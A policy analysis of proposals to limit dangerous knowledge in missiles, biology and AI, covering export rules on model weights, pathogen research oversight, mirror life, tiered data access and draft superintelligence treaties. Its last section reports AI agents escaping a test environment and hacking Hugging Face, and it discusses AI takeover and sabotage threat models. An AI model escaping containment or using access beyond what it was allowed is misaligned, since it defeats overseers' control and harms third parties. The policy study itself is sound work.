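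Once investigators suspect someone, they can search business correspondence and payment records, as well as the documents that experts often carry when they travel to give advice. These methods are more useful for proving a violation than for discovering one. Bromley and Maletta relied largely on interviews and a workshop with officials and exporters. These sources give good evidence of the difficulties people face but cannot show how much controlled information gets out, and nobody has a reliable count of the transfers that went unnoticed.

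They mainly recommend combining export licensing with visa checks, reviews of foreign takeovers and self-regulation by research institutes. They also want the suppliers' groups to agree on what "basic scientific research" and "public domain" mean. Agreed definitions would remove some of the unevenness but would not make a conversation any easier to detect.

### Adding know-how to the missile list

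A more ambitious proposal is to add a category for human and technical expertise to the Missile Technology Control Regime's list. Montiel (2025), a graduate student at American University, proposes this in *Intangible Threats*, an essay for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Montiel argues that the basic theory of nuclear weapon design is widely available, but the engineering of reliable long-range missiles is still closely guarded and therefore worth protecting.

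Governments would use a common checklist to judge how much each missile specialist could help a foreign programme. Specialists planning to visit certain countries would need a licence for any sensitive knowledge they meant to share. Companies and universities would install software that blocks classified or controlled documents from leaving their networks. States would move most missile research, including work by start-ups, into secure facilities. Because the regime is not legally binding, Montiel expects members to adopt these measures gradually, and he sees this as an advantage.

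The regime's list already covers technical assistance, so the new element is that officials would assess people before they had passed anything on. The software would help with documents but not with conversations, which existing controls handle worst. The proposal also raises a diplomatic problem. Montiel names India among the destinations that might call for restrictions, but India joined the regime in 2016, and the members decide by consensus. He also describes American controls as applying to government-funded research and missing the rest. The National Academies give nearly the opposite account, in which fundamental research is exempt whoever pays for it, and the scientists who most need licences are those doing proprietary work for companies.

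### AI model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule specifically for model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which also restricted advanced chips. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. Companies based in the United States and a group of allied countries could move weights among most of their own sites without applying for a licence each time.

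The requirement never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. Model weights remained subject to the general export rules, including the catch-all controls. A developer who knew that a foreign customer wanted an unpublished model for a weapons programme could still need a licence, but the model's size alone no longer triggered one.

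The rule followed the older pattern quite closely. It used a measurable threshold to decide what was on the list, so it was open to Kamel's objection that better algorithms make fixed computing limits out of date. It also kept the exemption for published information, so a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but could have posted them publicly online without it. This exemption gives up more control over weights than over an engineering drawing, because someone with the drawing still has to build the design, while someone with the weights has the working model.

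## What limits on knowledge have been proposed for biology?

Export controls stop applying once information is public, and biologists publish most of what they find. People who want stronger limits on dangerous biology have therefore proposed acting earlier, by reviewing experiments before they begin, forbidding a few of them, or keeping certain data out of open databases. None of these proposals has become a treaty, and the widest agreement so far is about a kind of organism that nobody has made.

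### Why biology is the hard test

Nuclear inspectors can use a threshold such as 8 kilograms of plutonium because plutonium doesn't grow. A population of bacteria that doubles every hour goes from one cell to more than 16 million in a day, so inspectors can't safely ignore even a tiny quantity of a living agent. Equipment is also a poor sign of a weapons programme, because vaccine makers and university laboratories use much the same machines.

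The Biological Weapons Convention bases its limits on purpose and has no inspectors. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the American official John Bolton called the draft verification protocol "dead".

Steinbruner (2002), in *Protective Oversight of Biotechnology*, argued that nobody can reliably tell dangerous biological work from legitimate work without guessing at intentions. He thought legitimate scientists were probably a greater danger than malicious ones, because they work at the frontier, where surprises happen. He borrowed his remedy from the rule that nobody may ever control a nuclear weapon alone, and proposed that no research team should conduct inherently dangerous experiments without independent oversight.

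### The Maryland system

Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues at the University of Maryland turned this principle into a detailed design in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007). A treaty would make their proposed Biological Research Security System compulsory for academic, commercial and government laboratories everywhere. The level of review would depend on how much harm the research could do.

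| Level of concern | Research covered | Who would approve it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Work with eradicated diseases or the most dangerous known pathogens, or work that could create something significantly worse | An international authority | 45 days |
| Moderate | Work on listed agents such as anthrax, especially work that would make them more useful as weapons | A national authority | 60 days |
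| Potential | Work that could make an otherwise unthreatening agent destructive, and the remaining work with listed agents | A local committee | 45 days |

The three levels are based on a chart that plots each pathogen's ability to spread against the harm it does to those infected. An experiment that could move a pathogen into a more dangerous zone gets the review required for that zone. The approach can therefore cover pathogens that don't exist yet, unlike a list of named agents. But Steinbruner and colleagues admit that scientists have no agreed measurements of either property, even for the best-known pathogens, and that predicting an experiment's effect is harder still.

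Scientists, students and technical staff would each need a personal licence before proposing any covered work. They would have to show that they were qualified, had biosecurity training, and had no disqualifying history, such as a safety violation. The licence would last up to five years. The laboratory would need its own licence, and the authorities would vet cleaners and secretaries who worked there.

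A licensed researcher would then send questionnaires about the project to the appropriate reviewers. The reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the agent already exists in nature, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether countermeasures are available. They could approve the project, require changes or refuse it. The local committee would have at least five voting members, including one representative of the public. Projects of extreme concern would need the national authority's support before international review, which the senior scientists would have to attend. Researchers would report back on their results, twice a year for projects reviewed at the international level.

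Reviewers would also decide whether the results could be released. The normal answer would be yes. Steinbruner and colleagues adapted their test from a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had considered whether American science was helping the Soviet military. Reviewers could restrict results only if all of these conditions held:

- The field is moving quickly, and little time passes between a discovery and its use.
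- The technology has a direct military use, or is dual-use and concerns processes or production.
- The information would soon give someone seeking biological weapons a significant new capability.
- Nobody else could supply the information, or everyone who could is also keeping it secure.
- The restriction would not seriously hamper people responsible for public health.

The fourth condition would rule out most secrecy imposed too late. If reviewers restricted a result, anyone with a legitimate need could still apply to see it, and the decision would depend on professional qualifications and a documented record of responsibility, not on nationality. The system would therefore treat states alike but give only some scientists access.

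The burden would be small by the group's own count. They surveyed American journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005 and found that the rules would have covered 2,574 researchers at 310 facilities, and less than 1 per cent of publications on bacteria, viruses and prions. About 82 per cent of those researchers would have dealt only with a local committee, and 7 per cent only with the international authority. But a survey of published articles misses secret work. Steinbruner and colleagues expected companies and defence laboratories to be the hardest to persuade to join, since the international authority could demand relevant information despite claims of commercial or national secrecy.

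These proposals had one working precedent. The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews all research on live smallpox virus, which only two authorised laboratories hold, one in the United States and one in Russia. Its decisions are not legally binding, yet by 2007 no scientist in either country was known to have broken them. That is encouraging, but overseeing two known sites is far easier than finding every laboratory that might do comparable work.

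### Esvelt's pandemic test ban

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a much narrower rule than licensing a broad range of research. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he called for a "pandemic test-ban treaty". It would ban the handful of laboratory experiments that can substantially raise scientists' confidence that a particular virus, natural or engineered, could cause a new pandemic.

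Nuclear safeguards control scarce material, on the assumption that knowledge is common. Esvelt thinks the reverse is true of pandemic viruses, where the ability to make one is common and the knowledge of which virus to make is scarce. He estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could already follow the more straightforward methods for making a virus from its published genome. He started with about 2,500 American doctorates in virology over 20 years, added three times as many scientists in related fields, and tripled the total because the United States trains about a third of the world's supply. He wrote that these people lacked a credible example of a virus that would start a new pandemic. Identifying one and publishing its genome would therefore be a form of proliferation, because thousands of people would gain access to the virus at once.

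The estimate measures training, not intent or success. Esvelt's argument needs only a few capable people, though, since one release could be enough.

Esvelt called the experiments the virological equivalent of nuclear tests, because until someone performs them nobody will believe that a virus could kill millions. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because mainly the country that conducts a nuclear test learns from it, whereas every reader can learn from a published virus test. A nuclear explosion also produces a seismic signal that is hard to fake, while anyone can invent laboratory data. Esvelt argued that other states would therefore doubt a rogue government's claims, so the treaty would only have to stop reputable scientists who had not thought about security. If he is right, the treaty could achieve much of its purpose without an inspectorate.

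In one passage Esvelt describes a ban on disseminating the results, but his formal recommendation would forbid the experiments themselves. Banning the experiments fits his reasoning better, because a ban on dissemination alone would let governments identify dangerous viruses in secret. He warns against this elsewhere because secrets leak and other states would suspect a weapons programme. He preferred a new treaty to reinterpreting the Biological Weapons Convention, which also encourages scientific exchange.

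Esvelt's case rests on comparing the risks of natural and deliberate pandemics. He suggested that there are more than a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses in nature as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century, so each virus has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic naturally in that time. He then assumed that once a virus had been identified, there would be a 1 per cent chance each year that someone would deliberately release it, or about one expected release per century. On those figures, identifying a virus would lead to about a hundred deaths for every life it might save.

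The 1 per cent figure is a judgement based on a few cases, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included a trained virologist. If the annual risk were 0.01 per cent, expected deaths and lives saved would be roughly equal. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between these figures, but the possible scale of the harm is a reason not to assume the lower one.

Esvelt would spend the money on faster responses instead. He would equip communities at high risk of animal viruses to sequence a new virus within a day of detecting an epidemic, and have manufacturers produce 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine within ten days.

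### The case for doing the experiments

Researchers who defend this kind of work want to know which viruses to watch for and prepare against, and they had made much of their case before Esvelt wrote. In the H5N1 bird flu experiments, the mutations that made the virus spread between ferrets all existed in natural strains, though not together in any one of them. Lewis and colleagues report the argument that officials who knew these mutations could look for them in birds and recognise a growing danger.

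Some experts similarly thought that publishing the mousepox experiment had helped security, because it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough against an altered smallpox virus and prompted work on drugs. The Australian government also saw a safety benefit, since another group might otherwise have made the same kind of change to a contagious virus without expecting the result.

Esvelt replies that scientists can develop vaccines and antiviral drugs without testing whether a virus could cause a pandemic. This is convincing for viruses that already infect people, but less so when governments have to choose which of many animal viruses to develop vaccines against in advance, because his proposed ban would remove some of the evidence for that choice.

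The value of the evidence is disputed. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such research, argues in *More tedium to call out* that virologists have never predicted a pandemic and that nobody foresaw COVID-19. Surveillance could still be useful if it showed that a known virus had become more dangerous. But defenders would have to show that health officials had acted differently because of what they learned from it.

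### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted one treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, he reviewed the Biological Weapons Convention and the agreements on biodiversity and genetically modified organisms, and concluded that none dealt adequately with the danger of a global catastrophe from bioengineering. He saw that danger as immediate and those from nanotechnology and AI as lying in the future.

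His treaty would be based on the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. A body of experts would make decisions, with a review mechanism and a role for the public. The treaty would also regulate scientists, safeguard laboratories and oversee scientific publication.

Wilson distrusted scientists' assessments of their own projects. His example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by CERN. Opponents who thought it might cause a disaster struggled to get a court to consider their case, and CERN's scientists had a possible conflict of interest in judging the risk.

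This supports independent review, but the treaty's breadth would make it hard to apply. Wilson borrows a rough threshold in which an event that killed 10 million people would count as a global catastrophe and one that killed 10,000 would not. Experts would have to apply a threshold like this before an experiment, when its worst outcome is least certain. A precautionary rule that covered every imaginable catastrophe would stop much harmless work, but requiring good evidence of the danger would make the rule hardly precautionary.

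### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Natural proteins use one form and DNA uses the other, and a mirror organism would reverse both. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but no one has made a living mirror cell.

In December 2024 more than 30 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal Science against making mirror bacteria. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The group said mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Several signatories had previously hoped to make them, including recipients of a $3 million American grant to do so.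 Their 300-page technical report used words such as "may" and "possible" throughout, since nobody could test the danger directly.

The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they also believed nobody was actively trying to create mirror bacteria. This makes mirror life unusually suited to an equal ban on creating knowledge, because no country would have to give up an organism it already had, and scientists could keep most of the medical benefits by working with molecules alone.

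Some researchers who usually resist limits have accepted this one. In June 2026, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded that making mirror organisms failed their risk-benefit test. Wain-Hobson calls them fierce supporters of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities.

Governments have done less. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a July 2026 study by the research institute RAND, recommends that the United States work with China, share risk assessments openly and develop monitoring. It warns that an agreement only among American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Governments need to act before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because the knowledge to reproduce it could then spread quickly, as RAND's *Mirror Life* explains.

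By July 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the WHO had published short papers on the risks of mirror life. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly called for national and international frameworks, and the British government had promised to work on the problem, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks. These steps did not amount to a ban. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses.

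The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, has convened an international group that is preparing recommendations on mirror life. According to the Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, the group's four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. The group will have to say where useful work on molecules becomes dangerous work towards an organism. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. So the widespread agreement about the final organism does not extend to all the steps before it.

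### Tiered access to data for AI

A newer proposal would limit who can use data from experiments, but not the experiments themselves. Biological AI models learn from large collections of genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, and a sufficiently capable model might help design a more dangerous virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of access control. The vast majority of biological data would be in the lowest level, which would have no restrictions.

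The next level would cover general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, with logs of who used it. The third level would hold data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and users would need an accredited identity to obtain it. The fourth level would hold data on what makes human viruses spread or cause severe illness, and each use would need approval. The highest level would hold data on variants more dangerous than those known in nature, and users would be screened in advance. For the top two levels, scientists would work inside a secure computing system. They would send their code to the data, and checkers would examine the results before releasing them.

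Early evidence supports the link between data and capability. The developers of two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, and the models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, its predictions about such viruses improved. So when one developer leaves out data, the protection is limited while the data remain public.

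The tiers would apply only to new data. This avoids a futile attempt to recall what people have already downloaded, but it also limits the benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences how well viruses will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the upper tiers protect. If models can learn enough from old sequences, the tiers will need revision.

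In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, committees would check the classification within a fixed time, and the Board would handle the most worrying cases. Researchers could appeal. Unlike many American rules on research, these rules would apply to privately funded scientists as well as government-funded ones. Bloomfield and colleagues say that other countries with major biological laboratories would have to adopt similar rules for the system to last.

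The strongest objection is that such measures could slow the response to a pandemic, which they are meant to prevent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Vaccine designers used the genome, along with early studies of how the virus enters cells, before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research might have fallen into the upper levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January nobody knew how significant this one would become. An exemption that took effect automatically when a new virus began infecting people would avoid waiting for a committee, but it would also release sensitive data in some outbreaks that turned out to be small.

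Some scientists support the idea, but no law requires it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Imperiale, who has defended contested virus experiments, co-wrote the article, so at least one defender of such experiments supports limits on the resulting data.

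*Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, recommends a single entry point through which researchers could find high-quality data, while the government keeps bulk and sensitive American data from China. Access would depend partly on a user's country, rather than on identity and purpose as Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

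### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland system | Starting certain experiments and, rarely, releasing results | All scientists and laboratories doing covered work | Local, national and international reviewers | Proposal |
| Esvelt's test ban | Identifying viruses that could cause pandemics, and publishing the results | All member states equally | Governments, when they agreed the list of experiments | Proposal |
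| Wilson's treaty | Dangerous work in three fields, and its publication | Member states, which would regulate their scientists | An international body of experts | Proposal |
| Mirror-life restraint | Creating mirror organisms, but not mirror molecules in general | Nobody by law; scientists who accept it | Scientists and funders, until governments act | Voluntary restraint; policy proposals in preparation |
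| Data tiers | Access to new pathogen data | All scientists in countries that adopt the rules | An independent board and review committees | Proposal; some AI developers omit viral data voluntarily |

These proposals would have had different effects on the H5N1 study that led to the Dutch licence dispute. Under the Maryland system, the team would have needed national or international approval before starting. Esvelt's stronger ban would have forbidden the decisive test. The data tiers would have let the work go ahead but restricted access to the detailed results.

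Esvelt's ban would be the quickest to apply, because governments would make the main judgement once, in the treaty. It would also become outdated the fastest if scientists found other ways to identify a dangerous virus. The Maryland reviewers could adapt to new methods case by case, but states would have to let an international body refuse research in their own territory. The data tiers could begin in a single country, but protecting its data would do little for security if a laboratory elsewhere published the same measurements.

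## What would a treaty on AI knowledge contain?

A treaty on AI can limit something measurable, whereas people who want limits on biology mostly have to judge experiments one at a time. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) those chips perform is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Drafts of AI treaties therefore begin with computing, but the most detailed one also bans research.

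Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They fear that such an AI would disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction, and they argue that governments should not accept even a 10 per cent chance of this. They do not try to defend their view of the danger in full, and a reader who thinks the chance is far lower will find their measures disproportionate.

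### Limits on training and chips

The draft sorts training by the amount of computing it uses.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The state reports it in advance, with the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

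The upper limit was already below the state of the art when Scher and colleagues wrote. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. The draft would let people keep using these models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so nobody could prevent their use, but governments could still prevent major improvements to them. An international technical body could make exceptions for uses like medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the limit.

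Nobody can test in advance whether a model will be superintelligent, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

The rule on chips supports the rule on training. Within 120 days, the draft would require members to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip designed by Nvidia, in a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractical. In 2025 a set of 16 cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few individuals.

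### The research ban

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- ways to train models on scattered computers outside the monitored sites, or to get round the training limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

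The last two are included partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The restrictions cover every approach to AI, including ones nobody has developed yet. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. That line may be hard to draw, because the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation.

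The draft divides restricted research into two levels. Governments could allow "controlled" research if they monitored it and opened it to international review, but they would have to stop "prohibited" research. The draft leaves the technical body's Research Controls division to decide later which level each of the four kinds of research belongs to, and the division could revise its decisions. A scientist therefore could not tell from the treaty alone whether a project was forbidden.

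Members also could not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the draft's examples include funding, supervising, teaching and publishing it. This ban would close several gaps in older rules. It would bind every member, unlike the NPT's ban on giving assistance, and it would apply to a university lecture or a journal article, unlike export controls. It would also apply when a company in one country hired someone in a second to run chips in a third.

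Each member would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary and to punish those who crossed it. Scher and colleagues leave the penalties to national law, but they suggest that governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense. Scientists who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it to the agency, which would have to contain the discovery and pass the report to Research Controls.

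This last arrangement is awkward because a separate article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives that bears on compliance. Under the draft's wording, the two governments most able to use a forbidden discovery would be the first to hear of it, and other members might never hear of it.

### Who would decide

Every member would have a representative in Research Controls, but the article gives no voting rule. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would hold the power, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general could widen or narrow the list of restricted research at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. So if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, either government could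 end an emergency ban on it by withholding its consent.

The council could also amend the treaty without the other members, who could only suggest changes. That is more power than the NPT gives its five nuclear-weapon states, which can block an amendment but cannot impose one. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement, arguing that it reflects where AI development happens and that rules on a fast-moving technology are easier to change when few governments have to agree. They leave open which other states might negotiate a seat on the council.

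### What states outside the treaty would be denied

Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips, or chip factories, that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Even ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation, and the definition covers the processors in most modern phones and laptops. Sales of chip-making machines between members would need the council's unanimous approval, because a state might join, build up an industry and then leave.

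Companies in countries outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips in member states and use existing models over the internet, although Scher and colleagues mention cutting off both as a possible further step. They present access to chips as a reason to join.

The draft also tries to stop states from avoiding its rules by not joining, as India, Israel and Pakistan did with the NPT, and it allows force if necessary. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, a member could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Prohibited research could be grounds for such an attack if it was aimed at superintelligence. Force would be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, and the council would review each case. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

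A state leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice (the NPT requires three), hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and accept that other states might still attack it if it pursued superintelligence. These terms deal with the problem that arose when North Korea left the NPT with its nuclear programme intact. The state's researchers would keep their knowledge, but it would be less dangerous without chips.

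### Why limiting chips is not enough

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and give three reasons for doing it anyway.

Steady improvement in algorithms led Kamel to doubt fixed thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, even without better chips.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed for what now takes 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s |
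|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 18 minutes |

If training efficiency keeps improving by a factor of three each year, a developer could match today's banned models in a little over four years without passing 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller clusters, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers would be possible and think it would be wrong. A research ban could be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of three to one and a half, the four years would become eleven.

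They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments can adjust their limits to a steady trend, but a jump could make those limits obsolete before anyone noticed.

The last reason is that a very different approach to AI might work with far less computing power, so counting chips would not detect it. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, and the ban would be hardest to enforce in this case. Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

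The first two reasons are strong if the aim is to hold AI below a fixed level for decades. They matter less for a short pause, during which governments could lower the limits once or twice without affecting ordinary computer owners. The case for banning research therefore depends largely on how long the halt must last, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe.

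### The downsides its authors admit

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks in their introduction. The world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They also accept that a government could abuse a system that concentrates chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That danger is serious, but it outweighs the risk of government abuse only if superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive without a treaty.

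The draft is also lenient in letting the world keep its AI chips, so a state that openly broke the agreement might succeed before others could stop it. Destroying the chips would give other states perhaps a decade's warning, but people would lose the use of existing AI.

The choice to control training but not the everyday running of models also depends on timing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Once models can do much of the research themselves, banning human research would not be enough. A treaty would also have to police what people use models for, which is more intrusive.

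### A cap with no research ban

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would limit only computing. Every member would ban AI systems, civilian or military, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Members would also regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP and ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little computing they took. Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

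The draft does not ban research into better methods. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, on the understanding that it would have to fall as methods improved. This partly meets Kamel's objection, and scientists could keep publishing. But because members would still allow the research that makes the cap less effective, they would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years to hold capabilities steady, if methods improved at the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

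In another way, Miotti's draft is the stricter of the two. It would require states to ban the possession, transfer and use of systems above the cap as well as their development, so companies would have to give up any they had already built. Each time the cap fell, some older models would also become illegal unless members exempted them. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would become illegal after one year if the cap fell in step with progress, although the model would be no more dangerous than before.

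An international agency would study powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The draft is unclear about whether the agency could exceed the cap to gather that evidence. If so, it would be the only body allowed to exceed it.

### Denying AI to rogue actors only

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national strategy and contains no treaty text. It would let the leading states go on developing AI. The only spread it would limit is to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It compares AI chips to uranium. Governments would track the location of advanced chips and stop smugglers, while developers would guard the weights of their best models against theft and screen out malicious users.

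Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage, rather than a treaty, to restrain the great powers. They think a state that made a bid for dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of attack, but they would combine it with published limits and a procedure for settling disputes. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting the thresholds for escalation among the hard problems still to solve. Without agreed thresholds, a state might not know it had gone too far until it was attacked.

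Their strategy requires much less of governments, since every state has a reason to keep weapons from terrorists and none has to give up its own AI. But it does not stop anyone from building superintelligence if rivals fail to notice the project or decide not to attack it. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous in a responsible state as in a rogue one, so they reject racing ahead while slowing opponents.

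### Two classes or one?

| Proposal | Form | Creating knowledge | Passing it on | Having access to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Equal ban among members, run by two of them; outsiders form a lower class | No member may train above 10^24 FLOP or do prohibited research | No member may fund, teach or publish prohibited research | Members may run existing models; outsiders may not own large AI chip clusters |
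| Miotti | Equal ban | No member may develop systems above the cap; research on methods stays lawful | No transfer of systems above the cap | No possession or use of systems above the cap |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Two-class, without a treaty | Leading states may continue, at the risk of sabotage | Chips and weights kept from rogue actors | States may hold advanced AI; rogue actors may not |

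Scher and colleagues' draft fits the grid least well. The United States and China would have to stop training larger models, as every other member would, whereas the nuclear-weapon states keep the weapons they forbid to others. But the two countries would keep control of the rules and most of the information. Companies could also keep the models they had trained before the treaty, and other members would have no right to see them, so an equal ban on new models would preserve the lead of whoever had the best old ones.

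### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have discussed AI safety a good deal since the summer of 2026, but none of their agreements limits knowledge. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents, and several heads of AI companies called for slower development, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times.

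On 21 September, Norway and Finland issued a joint statement with leaders from about twenty other governments and the European Commission. The text on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. The draft treaties also use thresholds, but under this proposal crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a ban. The statement is not binding, and its first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed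 out.

The US and Chinese governments, which would run Scher and colleagues' treaty, met in Washington later that week. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

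Scher and colleagues recommend that governments set up a hotline immediately, and Miotti's draft requires one. But rivals who relied on mutual sabotage would need a hotline just as much, to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, so the new channel does not show that the two countries are moving towards a ban.

Trump's remarks suggest that they are not. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues most need Washington to give up its lead and let Chinese inspectors in, and he was refusing to do either. Bostrom's argument about military technology suggests the opposite, since a country far ahead of its rivals can slow down with the least risk. Xi said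 that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with almost any policy.

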